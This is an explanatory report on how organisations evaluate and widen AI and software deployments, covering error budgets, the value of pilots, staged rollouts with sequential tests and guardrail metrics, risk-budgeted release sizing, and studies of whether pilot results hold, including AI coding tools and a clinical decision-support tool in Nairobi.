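To compare the AI system with the previous process, the shop should compare all refunds before the change with all refunds after it. Separate error rates for the system and the clerks can mislead. If the system takes the simplest 60% of refund requests and leaves the rest to clerks, its error rate will look good, and the clerks' rate will get worse because they now handle only the hard cases.

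Averages can also hide which customers the errors affect. A system that wrongly refuses 2% of requests overall might do so 1% of the time for the nine-tenths of customers who write in English and 11% of the time for everyone else. A shop would miss this difference if it reported only the total or compared only men with women.

The cost per correct outcome should include everything the service needs to work. In one of Srivastava's invented designs, a person approves every refund. The system saves $2.00 per case, but review costs $1.80 and the remaining errors cost $0.30, so the shop loses $0.10 per case. At 600 cases a day, this design passes the risk check but loses about $21,900 a year, and it would look successful on a dashboard that showed only handling time.

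Drift can make last year's results misleading even if nobody changes the software. A new returns policy alters what customers ask for, and fraudsters learn which wording works. The shop should compare new results with its original baseline, because a system that gets slightly worse each month can pass every month-to-month check.

### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, an approach to running online services that Google developed, has the error budget as one of its main tools. An error budget is the number of failures a service may have before the team must slow down. Roth (2015) wrote in *(Un)Reliability Budgets* that most outages at Google came from deploying a change. Developers wanted to release features quickly and reliability engineers wanted to avoid outages, so the budget gave both groups a number to work from.

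The error budget is 100% minus the service's target. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes a game service with a target of 99.9%. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 of them may fail. If more fail, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. The team must also formally review any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

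Google Cloud (2018) called a full halt a last resort and suggested alternatives, such as agreeing that developers will spend more of their time on reliability. In another Google Cloud example, half of a service fails for an hour and nobody knows why. Developers join the investigation for a week, and the team pauses new features only if they still can't find the cause.

The refund shop could set a target of 99.8% correct payments. With 40,000 requests a year, that gives it a budget of about six wrong payments every four weeks. If it used up the budget, a freeze on software changes might not help, because the errors could come from customers who have learned to trick the system. The shop would do better to narrow the operating scope, perhaps by lowering the payment cap or bringing back human approval.

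The shop would also find its errors harder to count. Monitoring software can detect whether a server replied, but a person often has to judge whether a refusal was fair. If the team that wants to expand the system also marks its answers, it can protect the budget by calling errors "customer misunderstandings". Thurgood anticipated a similar problem, and his team must work on reliability if correctly labelled errors would have broken the target. The shop could have someone outside the project mark a random sample of the answers.

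Lowering the target is an even simpler way to stay within budget. Google lets teams do this when they are struggling to launch features, which may be sensible for a video site. In a service that affects people's health or money, the team that benefits from a looser target shouldn't be able to set it alone.

Error budgets also treat failures as interchangeable, which they often aren't. In Google's example, an address book that fails to load a profile picture is an annoyance, but one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger even once could justify shutting down the whole service. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* rejects 100% reliability as a target, except for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. A prescribing system could have an error budget for slow replies, but it needs a separate stopping rule for dangerous prescriptions.

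### What is a pilot worth?

The value of sample information puts a price on what a pilot can teach. Suppose a tool has a 40% chance of gaining a company $1 million and a 60% chance of losing it $500,000. Adopting it blind is worth, on average:

0.4 × $1,000,000 − 0.6 × $500,000 = $100,000

Adopting the tool without a pilot has an expected value of $100,000 and doing nothing is worth zero, so the company would adopt. If it knew whether the tool was good, it would adopt only a good one, for an expected value of 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000. Perfect information therefore adds $300,000. No pilot can be worth more than perfect information, so the company can reject any pilot that costs more than $300,000 without further calculation. Srivastava applies this limit to a hypothetical live pilot of an autonomous refund system, which would cost $200,000 when perfect information is worth only $88,629.

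Real pilots make mistakes. Suppose this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the tool is good or bad. There is a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) that the tool is good and the pilot approves it, and a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the tool is bad and the pilot approves it anyway. In the other 56% of cases the company drops the tool and gets nothing. With the pilot, the decision is worth:

0.32 × $1,000,000 − 0.12 × $500,000 = $260,000

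That is $160,000 more than adopting the tool without a pilot, so the company should pay up to $160,000 for the pilot. But if the pilot were right only 57% of the time, it would be worth almost nothing, because even a bad result would barely justify dropping the tool.

Judging a pilot by use alone can be worse than running no pilot. Suppose staff use the tool heavily in 80% of pilots, whether it is good or bad, because their manager has told them to. A company that treats heavy use as success will adopt the tool 80% of the time without learning whether it works. If adopting without a pilot is worth $100,000, this approach is worth 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000, and the company has also paid for the pilot. Srivastava describes an invented customer-service assistant that performs well and is used often but still loses money.

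These sums include only the company's money. Suppose a bad tool also costs customers $400,000 through wrongful refusals. Adopting the tool without a pilot still gains the company $100,000 on average, but it costs customers $240,000 on average, for a combined loss of $140,000. If there is no pilot, it would therefore be better not to adopt the tool.

With the pilot, the total gain is 0.32 × $1,000,000 − 0.12 × $900,000 = $212,000. The pilot is worth more to everyone together than the $160,000 it is worth to the company, so the company may spend too little on it. But if the pilot covers 5% of customers, a bad tool costs them $20,000 during the pilot, or $12,000 on average, which reduces the total gain to $200,000.

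Including customers' losses improves the calculation, but one person's gain can still cancel out another's injury. An organisation can avoid this by keeping its limit on harm separate from its estimate of value. Srivastava does this with the company's losses. The most valuable refund design he compares is worth about $2 million a year but fails because its expected losses are 11% above the company's limit. Limiting it to 1,400 cases a day brings the losses within the limit and still leaves about $1.7 million. That limit covers only money lost on improper payments, so the shop would need another for customers whose refunds it wrongly refuses.

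## How do software firms decide when to widen a release?

Companies that run large websites and apps change their software so often that they use statistical rules for much of the decision about when to widen a release. They need one rule for detecting harm from a new version and another for how quickly to give it to more people if it seems harmless.

### A phased release, step by step

A phased release is a staged release in which the company picks at random who gets the new version at each step. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe a system built at Uber in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*. An engineer first defines who is eligible for the feature, such as everyone in the US with a certain Android version of the app. On the first day, a random 1% get the feature (the treatment group) and another 1% keep the old version (the control group). The other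 98% also keep the old version, but Uber leaves them out of the comparison. If nothing looks wrong, both groups grow to 5% on the second day, 20% on the third and 50% on the fourth. On the fifth day, everyone eligible gets the feature.

The treatment and control groups cover the same days, so a quiet Monday affects them equally. Uber also keeps them the same size. If only the treatment group grew, most of its results would come from the later days, and Uber would partly be comparing one day with another.

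During each step, Uber's system compares measures such as the share of sessions with an order or a crash. The release can then grow, hold at its current size or go back to zero. The system checks continuously for damage, while an ordinary A/B test usually shows whether a feature is a success, and analysts check it once, at the end. Zhao and colleagues recommend the system even for features that have passed an A/B test, because a feature tested in two cities may still fail in a third.

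All this requires a lot of traffic. The refund shop gets about 110 requests a day, so a 1% group would receive roughly one request a day. The shop would have to start with a much larger share or wait much longer at each step.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose a company uses a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two versions are identical. That rate holds only if the company checks the results once, because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) illustrates this with 10,000 simulations of the equivalent of tossing a fair coin 200 times, applying a standard test after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. In 16.5% of the simulations, at least one of the five checks wrongly indicated that the coin was unfair.

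Engineers often check far more than five times. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons at Netflix in which both versions were identical, and tested after every new pair of observations. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs, while their sequential test raised none.

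False alarms send developers looking for bugs that don't exist, and after enough of them, people stop trusting the alarms. But if the company waits until the end to check for bugs, a real one can hurt users the whole time.

### How sequential tests allow constant checking

A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%. One way to do this can be pictured as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new observation that the versions differ. If the versions are identical, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The company raises the alarm only if the gambler reaches $20, so it can look as often as it likes without pushing the chance of a false alarm above 1 in 20. A test of this kind raised false alarms in 3.1% of the coin simulations. Uber's test uses the same principle.

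A sequential test needs more data than a standard one to find small problems. If a firm uses 1,000 plays to estimate the share that start within two seconds, the formulas in the Netflix work give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for a standard estimate and about 9 for a sequential one. Halving a margin takes roughly four times as much data.

Netflix, which has plenty of data, first gives a new version to a small random group, in what engineers call a canary test. In one such test, the new version made users wait slightly longer for a video to start, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. They also compared the whole spread of waiting times instead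 of only the average, because a longer wait matters most to people whose connection is already slow. Netflix chose to describe these two successes, and in both the harm appeared almost immediately, so they don't show how long detection usually takes.

Even a sequential test raises too many alarms if it treats 50 sessions by one person as if they came from 50 people. Zhao and colleagues found this problem in Uber's data and corrected for it by measuring how much results varied between groups of users.

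A test that allows unlimited checks is also wasteful if the experiment has an end date. At Meta, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026, *Let Them Peek*) developed an alternative that limits the number of checks. From the fifth day, their system estimates each day how likely the experiment is to succeed if it runs to the end, and stops the experiment if that probability is high or low enough. On data from about 2,000 experiments, this cut the average length from 14 days to 8, with a false-positive limit of 10%.

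The method works only if staff follow it. If a team ignores a signal to abandon a feature and keeps collecting data, it gets extra chances to reach the launch threshold by luck. Waiting after a launch signal wastes time but doesn't cause false positives. Perini and colleagues would therefore let an automated agent carry out both kinds of decision. This is sensible for stopping a bad release but riskier for launching a good one, because staff often wait for other measures to settle, and the Meta rule tracks only one measure. A firm could instead decide beforehand how long the other measures need and build that delay into the rule.

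Tests that stop early on a good result also tend to overstate the benefit, since results inflated by luck reach the stopping threshold sooner. The measured benefit needs to be corrected downward before anyone uses it to plan.

### What a guardrail has to show

Spotify uses a written rule to combine many measures into one recommendation. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) divides the measures into four kinds, each with its own condition, and a change has to satisfy all four conditions.

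| Kind of measure | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one shows a significant improvement |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every one is shown not to have worsened by more than its margin |
| Deterioration | Share of users with a crash, plus all the measures above | None is significantly worse |
| Quality | Whether the two groups have the planned sizes | No check finds a fault in the experiment |

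A guardrail's margin is called a non-inferiority margin. Suppose Spotify will accept a fall of up to 1% in podcast listening. If the estimated change is −0.2% and the plausible range is −0.6% to +0.2%, the guardrail passes. If the estimate is the same but the range is −2% to +1.6%, it fails, because a fall of 2% is still plausible.

Many firms would pass both, because neither result is a statistically significant fall. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, points out that this common rule is easiest to pass with very little data, since a small experiment will rarely find a significant fall. Firms know about non-inferiority tests but often skip them, because ruling out even a small fall can take a very large number of users.

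Since a change must pass every guardrail, adding more guardrails doesn't raise the risk of releasing a change that breaks one, and Spotify can test each at the usual 5% level. But only one success measure has to improve. With five of them, a useless change gets five chances to look good, so Spotify would test each at 1%.

The second mistake is to hold back a good change, and every extra guardrail makes this more likely. A test's power is its chance of detecting what it is meant to detect, which for a guardrail is the chance that a harmless change passes. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change has about an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

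To fix this, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable chance of the second mistake, holding back a good change, by the number of guardrails plus one. If Spotify accepts a 20% chance of this mistake and has ten guardrails, each test may have only about a 1.8% chance (20% ÷ 11) of failing a good change. Each test therefore needs about 98% power, or slightly more once the deterioration and quality checks are included. By the standard formula, 98% power takes more than twice as many users as 80%. In their simulation with five success measures and five guardrails, all independent, the rule released a good change 26% of the time without corrections and 86% with them.

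Because adding a measure to the formal rule has drawbacks, teams are tempted to leave it out and then consider it informally anyway. The company still runs the risk but no longer knows how large it is.

Alcain and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach for changes that aren't meant to improve anything, such as moving to new servers. They calculate an expected loss by multiplying the chance that a measure got worse by how much worse it would be on average if it did. If the estimated change is zero, the expected loss is about 0.4% with a standard error of 1%, and about 1.2% with a standard error of 3%. Their rule sends a launch for review if the expected loss is at least 0.3% and blocks it above 1%. The usual rule would launch both changes, but theirs sends the first for review and blocks the second until the team collects more data.

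These thresholds came from only 17 past decisions by Meta's experts, three of them refusals. When the researchers predicted each decision from the other 16, they got all 14 approvals right but only two of the three refusals. A simpler rule based on the chance of harm did equally well, so the case for the new rule rests mostly on its logic.

Firms also differ on what should happen when a guardrail fails. Spotify's rule recommends against release. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help improve a recommendation service. There, severe damage blocks a change, moderate damage sends it to a person for review, and some measures are only monitored. Reviewing borderline cases saves some good changes, but an enthusiastic manager can also approve bad ones unless written rules limit what the reviewer may accept.

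### How fast to widen

An unsafe feature may not trigger an alarm if the test has too few users to reveal the problem. Uber therefore has separate rules for how fast to widen a release. The simplest is a fixed schedule. A power-based rule adds enough users to detect a fault of a chosen size by a chosen date. A risk-based rule adds as many users as it can while keeping the chance of exceeding a set loss below a limit.

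Zhao and colleagues compared the rules on data from a real, harmless release. They ran 200 trials of each rule on the unchanged data, and 200 more in which they made the new version about 5% worse on average.

| Rule | Hours to detect the harmful version | Hours to release the harmless version fully | Harmful releases that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, slower (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 58 | 67 | 12% |
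| Fixed schedule, faster (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based rule was the fastest in both cases, though it exceeded the loss limit slightly more often than the 10% it was designed to allow. On artificial data it was less safe than the slower fixed schedule, exceeding the limit in about 10% of trials compared with 5%. It is faster partly because it uses up the risk that the company has allowed. Zhao and colleagues think a fixed schedule is safe enough for most business purposes and recommend starting with one.

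### Setting the next group's size from a risk budget

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, developed a fuller version of the risk-based rule. The company sets a budget B for the total harm that the whole release may do. It also sets a tolerance δ (delta), the largest acceptable chance of using up the budget. The release must satisfy:

P(total harm stays below B) ≥ 1 − δ

Harm here means the total difference between what users given the new version did and what they would have done with the old one. With a budget of $10,000 and a δ of 5%, the company wants to be at least 95% sure of losing less than $10,000.

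The company divides δ between the stages. If the stages have tolerances Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, they must satisfy:

1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)… ≤ δ

With ten equal stages and a δ of 5%, each stage gets a tolerance of about 0.5%. The company then repeats these steps:

1. It chooses the stage's tolerance Δ and how much of the budget, b, the release may have used by the end of the stage. It can set b below B to save some for later.
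2. It estimates the average outcome per user for the new version (μ₁) and the old one (μ₀), by combining its earlier belief with the results so far. It also works out the variance of each estimate, v₁ and v₀, which measures how unsure it still is. If the earlier belief had variance v and n users have since produced results, the new variance is 1 ÷ (1/v + n/σ²), where σ² is the variance between individual users.
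3. For a possible group of m users, it predicts the total gain or loss by the end of the stage. M is the number of users treated so far, and S is the sum of their outcomes:

   mean = S + mμ₁ − (m + M)μ₀

   variance = m²v₁ + mσ₁² + (m + M)²v₀ + (m + M)σ₀²

4. It picks the largest m for which mean − z × √variance ≥ −b. The number z comes from the tolerance and is 1.645 when Δ is 5%.
5. It treats at most half of the available users, since two equal groups give the most precise comparison. If no group size meets the condition, it treats nobody.
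6. It runs the stage, adds the new results and returns to step 1.

Step 3 uses the old version's average because the company can't observe what treated users would have done without the new version. It has to estimate this from the control group, even for users it treated in earlier stages. The condition in step 4 becomes a quadratic equation in m, so a computer can solve it directly instead of simulating thousands of possible releases.

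### A worked example

Suppose a company has no results yet and thinks a new version is as likely to help as to harm. Its belief about the average effect per user has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1. Individual results vary by $20 around that average. The budget is $10,000 and the first stage's tolerance is 5%. Since M and S are both zero, the condition is:

1.645 × √(m² × 1² + m × 20²) ≤ 10,000

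Dividing by 1.645 and squaring gives m² + 400m ≤ 36.96 million, so m can be at most about 5,900 users.

Nearly all the risk comes from not knowing the average effect. With 5,900 users, this uncertainty contributes a standard deviation of $5,900 to the total, while individual variation contributes only about $1,500. Individual variation largely averages out in a big group, but if the new version is bad on average, every extra user adds to the loss. The number of users the formula allows therefore depends heavily on the company's starting belief. If the company had put the standard deviation of the average effect at $0.50 instead of $1, the formula would have allowed about 11,400 users, so an overconfident company would have exposed nearly twice as many people.

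After the first stage, the company has results from 5,900 treated users and, let's say, as many control users. Its uncertainty about the average effect falls from $1 to about $0.25. The table shows the next treatment group if the control group spends its usual amount, the company was equally unsure about both versions at the start, and the second stage also has a 5% tolerance and can use the whole budget. (Two stages at 5% use up a total tolerance of 9.75%.)

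| Average result per treated user | Total so far | Next treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| +$0.50 | +$2,900 | Half of all available users |
| $0 | $0 | About 18,000 |
| −$0.50 | −$2,900 | About 5,200 |
| −$1.00 | −$5,900 | About 1,200 |
| −$1.50 | −$8,800 | None |

The company triples the group even if the result is exactly zero, because a large loss per user is now much less likely. If the result is +$0.50, the chance that the new version is harmful on average is about 3%, which is within the tolerance, so only the cap of one half limits the group. If the result is −$1.50, the company has about $1,200 of its allowed loss left, but its estimate of its losses so far could easily be wrong by more than that, so it stops.

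A mildly bad result doesn't stop the release. After a result of −$0.50, the new version is probably harmful, yet the company may give it to another 5,200 people because it can still afford the loss. A company that wants to avoid this needs a separate stopping rule for evidence of harm, such as a sequential test.

In simulations by Li and colleagues with a tolerance of 5%, the release used up its budget only about 1.2% of the time, so the method was more cautious than necessary. They also compared it with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where data scientists had chosen the group sizes without a formal budget. With a suitable budget and tolerance, the algorithm produced roughly the same schedule. This comparison is only weak support for the method, because the researchers had to simulate the individual users, and with several settings to adjust, it isn't surprising that one combination came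 close to LinkedIn's schedule.

### What the algorithm assumes

The algorithm works only for harm that the company can measure. If the budget is set in dollars of lost orders, a change that misleads customers without reducing their orders uses none of the budget.

The harm must also appear before the company chooses the next group. If customers take a month to dispute a wrong refund, a release that widens every day will reach everyone before the first dispute arrives. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) develops estimates that stay valid as late results come in. But these estimates reflect only what is known so far, and the company may still have to follow every user for a set period before deciding.

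Harm has to be additive, meaning that a $1 loss to each of 500 people counts the same as a $500 loss to one person. One user's gain can cancel another's loss, as in the sums for a pilot's value, so the company still needs a separate limit on harm to each person.

The total also has to roughly follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), though individual results don't have to. Sums over many users tend towards a bell curve, so the method held up in simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. It works less well if most of the possible harm comes from a few very rare, very large losses.

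Finally, the release must affect only the users who receive it. If a new version of a ride-hailing app finds cars faster for the people who have it, everyone else may wait longer. The control group would then do worse than it would have without the release, making the new version seem better than it is.

The estimates from one stage apply to the next only if the effect stays about the same or improves. When Li and colleagues simulated a version that got worse at every stage, the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the tolerance because it kept basing group sizes on earlier, better results.

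## Do pilot results hold when a deployment widens?

A pilot's results usually hold only in part. The benefit often shrinks as a deployment widens, though in one large study of AI coding tools it grew. An improvement in the task itself may also never benefit patients or customers, or raise profits.

Most workplace pilots start with volunteers, who may differ from later users. Uber and other firms that release software to random groups avoid some of this problem, because their first 1% of users resemble the rest.

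### Why pilots tend to look good

Suppose a retail chain with 20 branches wants an AI tool to help clerks with refunds, and four branches volunteer to try it. The tool saves three minutes per refund in those branches, but it would save only one minute in the other 16, where the clerks are less keen and the computers are older. Even a perfect trial in the four branches would show a saving of three minutes. If every branch handles the same number of refunds, the average saving across the chain would be (4 × 3 + 16 × 1) ÷ 20 = 1.4 minutes per refund, less than half the pilot result.

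Clerks within a branch differ too. If they can choose whether to use the tool, the keenest will use it most, and they may have been the fastest already. The project team also gives a pilot more attention than a routine service. A developer can sit with the clerks in four branches for a week and fix whatever annoys them, but probably can't do that in 20.

A tool's novelty can raise or lower pilot results. Clerks may try harder with a new tool while managers are watching, then go back to their old habits. But they also need practice, so early results can be too low.

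Human review is harder to expand than software. A supervisor can read every refund when there are 30 a day, but not when there are 800. Choosing the chain's pilot branches at random would make them more representative, but the later branches would still get less help and more hurried reviewers.

### Evidence from energy saving and nudges

The best evidence on willing sites comes from Opower, a US programme that gives households information to encourage them to use less energy. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 randomised trials of the programme, involving 8.6 million households. Predictions based on detailed data from the first ten sites substantially overestimated the effect at the next 101.

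Each trial compared similar households at its own site, so the problem was which sites came first. Energy companies in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. The companies also started with customers who used a lot of energy, so the programme became less effective as they extended it to others. Ten randomised trials were not enough to predict the programme's wider effect, and that is far more trials than most companies run before they expand an AI system.

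Statistical adjustment can correct for measured differences between sites, but a World Bank blog post on the research points out that a site may succeed because of things that are hard to measure, such as close social networks. An organisation would therefore learn more by including a few reluctant sites in its pilot than by adding more volunteers.

Pilots can also mislead because people hear mainly about the successful ones. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. It compared trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two of the largest US "nudge units", which use these methods in government. The nudge units had run 126 trials covering 23 million people.

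The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the trials published in journals, but by only 1.4 points in those run by the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials, explains about 70% of the 7.3-point difference.

Selective publication exaggerates effects more when trials are small, because only a very large estimate can then reach statistical significance. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 points, and a small trial measures this with a standard error of 4 points. The estimate will be significant only if it is above about 7.8 points, so if journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate will be more than five times the true effect. The nudge-unit figures don't have this bias because they include every trial. DellaVigna and Linos knew of only 16 that anyone had written up as academic papers.

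Differences between the nudges account for most of the remaining gap. The fall from 8.7 to 1.4 points therefore mostly shows how far published successes can be from the average result, not how much a particular nudge weakens when a government expands it. A manager who reads about other companies' AI pilots faces the same problem, since companies choose which results to announce.

### Coding tools across a whole company

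In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within a year by using AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

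Average monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Not all of the increase came from AI. When the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and allowed for changes that affected everyone, they estimated that AI had raised output by about 46%. Two other methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. AI probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

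A short pilot would have underestimated the gain. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. In a separate month-by-month estimate, output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. This growth suggests that novelty was not the main cause, because a novelty effect should fade.

Other pilots at the same company could have overestimated AI's effect on output. Early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would have included that gap in the estimated effect. A pilot limited to new projects would also have overestimated the gains in older ones. Adoption raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older projects, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish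 from zero.

Early costs were also a poor guide to later ones. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose to only about 1.7 times their starting level over the same period, so spending on the tool per pull request increased more than tenfold.

The count of pull requests also did not show that human review was declining. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

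He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these rough measures can miss security flaws or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company could well have had a successful pilot, met its target and still been unsure whether its new review process was good enough.

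The setting was also favourable, with no limit on spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound. They cite a public-sector study of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, that found no significant change in productivity. In experiments on isolated tasks, AI made developers 21% to 56% faster, but experienced developers working on open-source projects were 19% slower with it.

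### More code, but not many more products

Even if people complete a task much faster, the organisation may not produce much more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each type of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

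| Output | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A pilot would have shown a 180% gain if it counted commits and a 30% gain if it counted releases. Both figures could be correct, but a manager who used the first to plan new products would expect far too many.

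Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, output at one stage is:

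output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code doubles and effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so improving the AI further would help less than speeding up review. These figures assume equal weights, which are only for illustration.

New software also has to find users. The number of new apps has risen across the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where finding users may be less of a problem.

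Heavy AI use is an even weaker guide to results than the number of commits. *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the US but had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

### A clinical tool in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied its AI tool, AI Consult, several times while extending its use. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda reviewed 100 cases and found that the advice was mostly good and none of it was unsafe. But the review didn't test whether clinicians would follow the advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good suggestions.

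Penda then made the tool run automatically. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits between the two groups. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

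In live use, the tool slowed down as simultaneous requests increased and advice arrived too late, so Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Clinicians also left many red warnings unresolved, and in the first month they did only slightly better at this than colleagues for whom the tool ran in shadow mode.

Penda responded with coaching. It appointed experienced users to help their colleagues and showed clinicians how they ranked in acting on red warnings. The tool's effect became stronger afterward, so the results reflect both the software and the coaching. A clinic that installs only the software shouldn't expect the same improvement.

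*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later, larger test of whether patients did better. The randomised trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinicians and over 9,000 patients.

| Question | Rollout, January to April 2025 | Trial, April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Were diagnoses better? | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
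| Was treatment better? | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high |
| Did patients do better? | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% without the tool (not significant) | Treatment failed for 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool (not significant) |
| Did the tool cause harm? | No case found | No serious harm attributed to the tool |

Clinicians' decisions improved in both studies, but neither study showed that patients recovered more often. The trial's estimate, adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, was that the tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%. The plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial neither demonstrated nor ruled out a benefit. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, which makes a small improvement hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that any benefit is probably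 modest.

Clinicians may also have followed too little of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%.

OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the rollout study and helped analyse it. The later trial included more outside researchers, though Penda staff worked on both. Both studies took place in the same network, so they can't show how the tool would work in clinics with worse computer systems or less enthusiastic managers. Allcott's energy results are a reason to be cautious about expanding to such clinics.

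### Does wider use bring profit?

Surveys cover more companies than these studies but measure results less well. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Among respondents whose organisations use AI, 44% said they were scaling it across the organisation, up from 38% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%.

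Individual benefits were much more common, with 80% of respondents who used AI at work saying it had made them more productive. A pilot that asks staff whether a tool saves them time could therefore get an excellent result in a company whose profits don't change. Staff may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on work that earns nothing. About one respondent in five said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

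The survey gives little support to the idea that wider use by itself will soon raise profits. But it can't show that scaling fails to raise them, because it relies on respondents' impressions instead of company accounts, and profits may take longer than a year to appear. Respondents also reported savings in particular departments even when they saw no effect on the whole organisation's profit.

A pilot failure rate means little without a definition of failure, a date for judging it and a fair sample of pilots, so the often-quoted claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail can't be read as the chance that the next one will. Penda's tool has met the aim of better clinical decisions but not yet the aim of fewer treatment failures. The software company was well short of its target after three months and reached it after ten. McKinsey's 37% can't be turned into a failure rate either, because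 the other 63% of respondents weren't reporting failed pilots. Some pilots also end early because they gave a useful answer, which Jowell would have counted as a success.

### When review can't keep up

Srivastava offers a way to calculate whether human review will still be good enough after a deployment expands. It is an untested prototype by a single author, but the arithmetic is useful. In his invented refund case, the expected annual loss is:

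L = 365 × V × q × (1 − d) × l

V is the number of refunds a day, q is the share that are improper, d is the share of those that the company stops before payment, and l is the loss from each one that gets through. If the company will accept an annual loss of A, it needs to stop at least:

d = 1 − A ÷ (365 × V × q × l)

A negative answer means that the company needs no extra control, which is the case at the pilot's 300 refunds a day. At 1,644 a day, with the figures given earlier (1% improper, $200 each, a limit of $300,000 a year), it must stop 75%:

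1 − 300,000 ÷ (365 × 1,644 × 0.01 × 200) = 0.75

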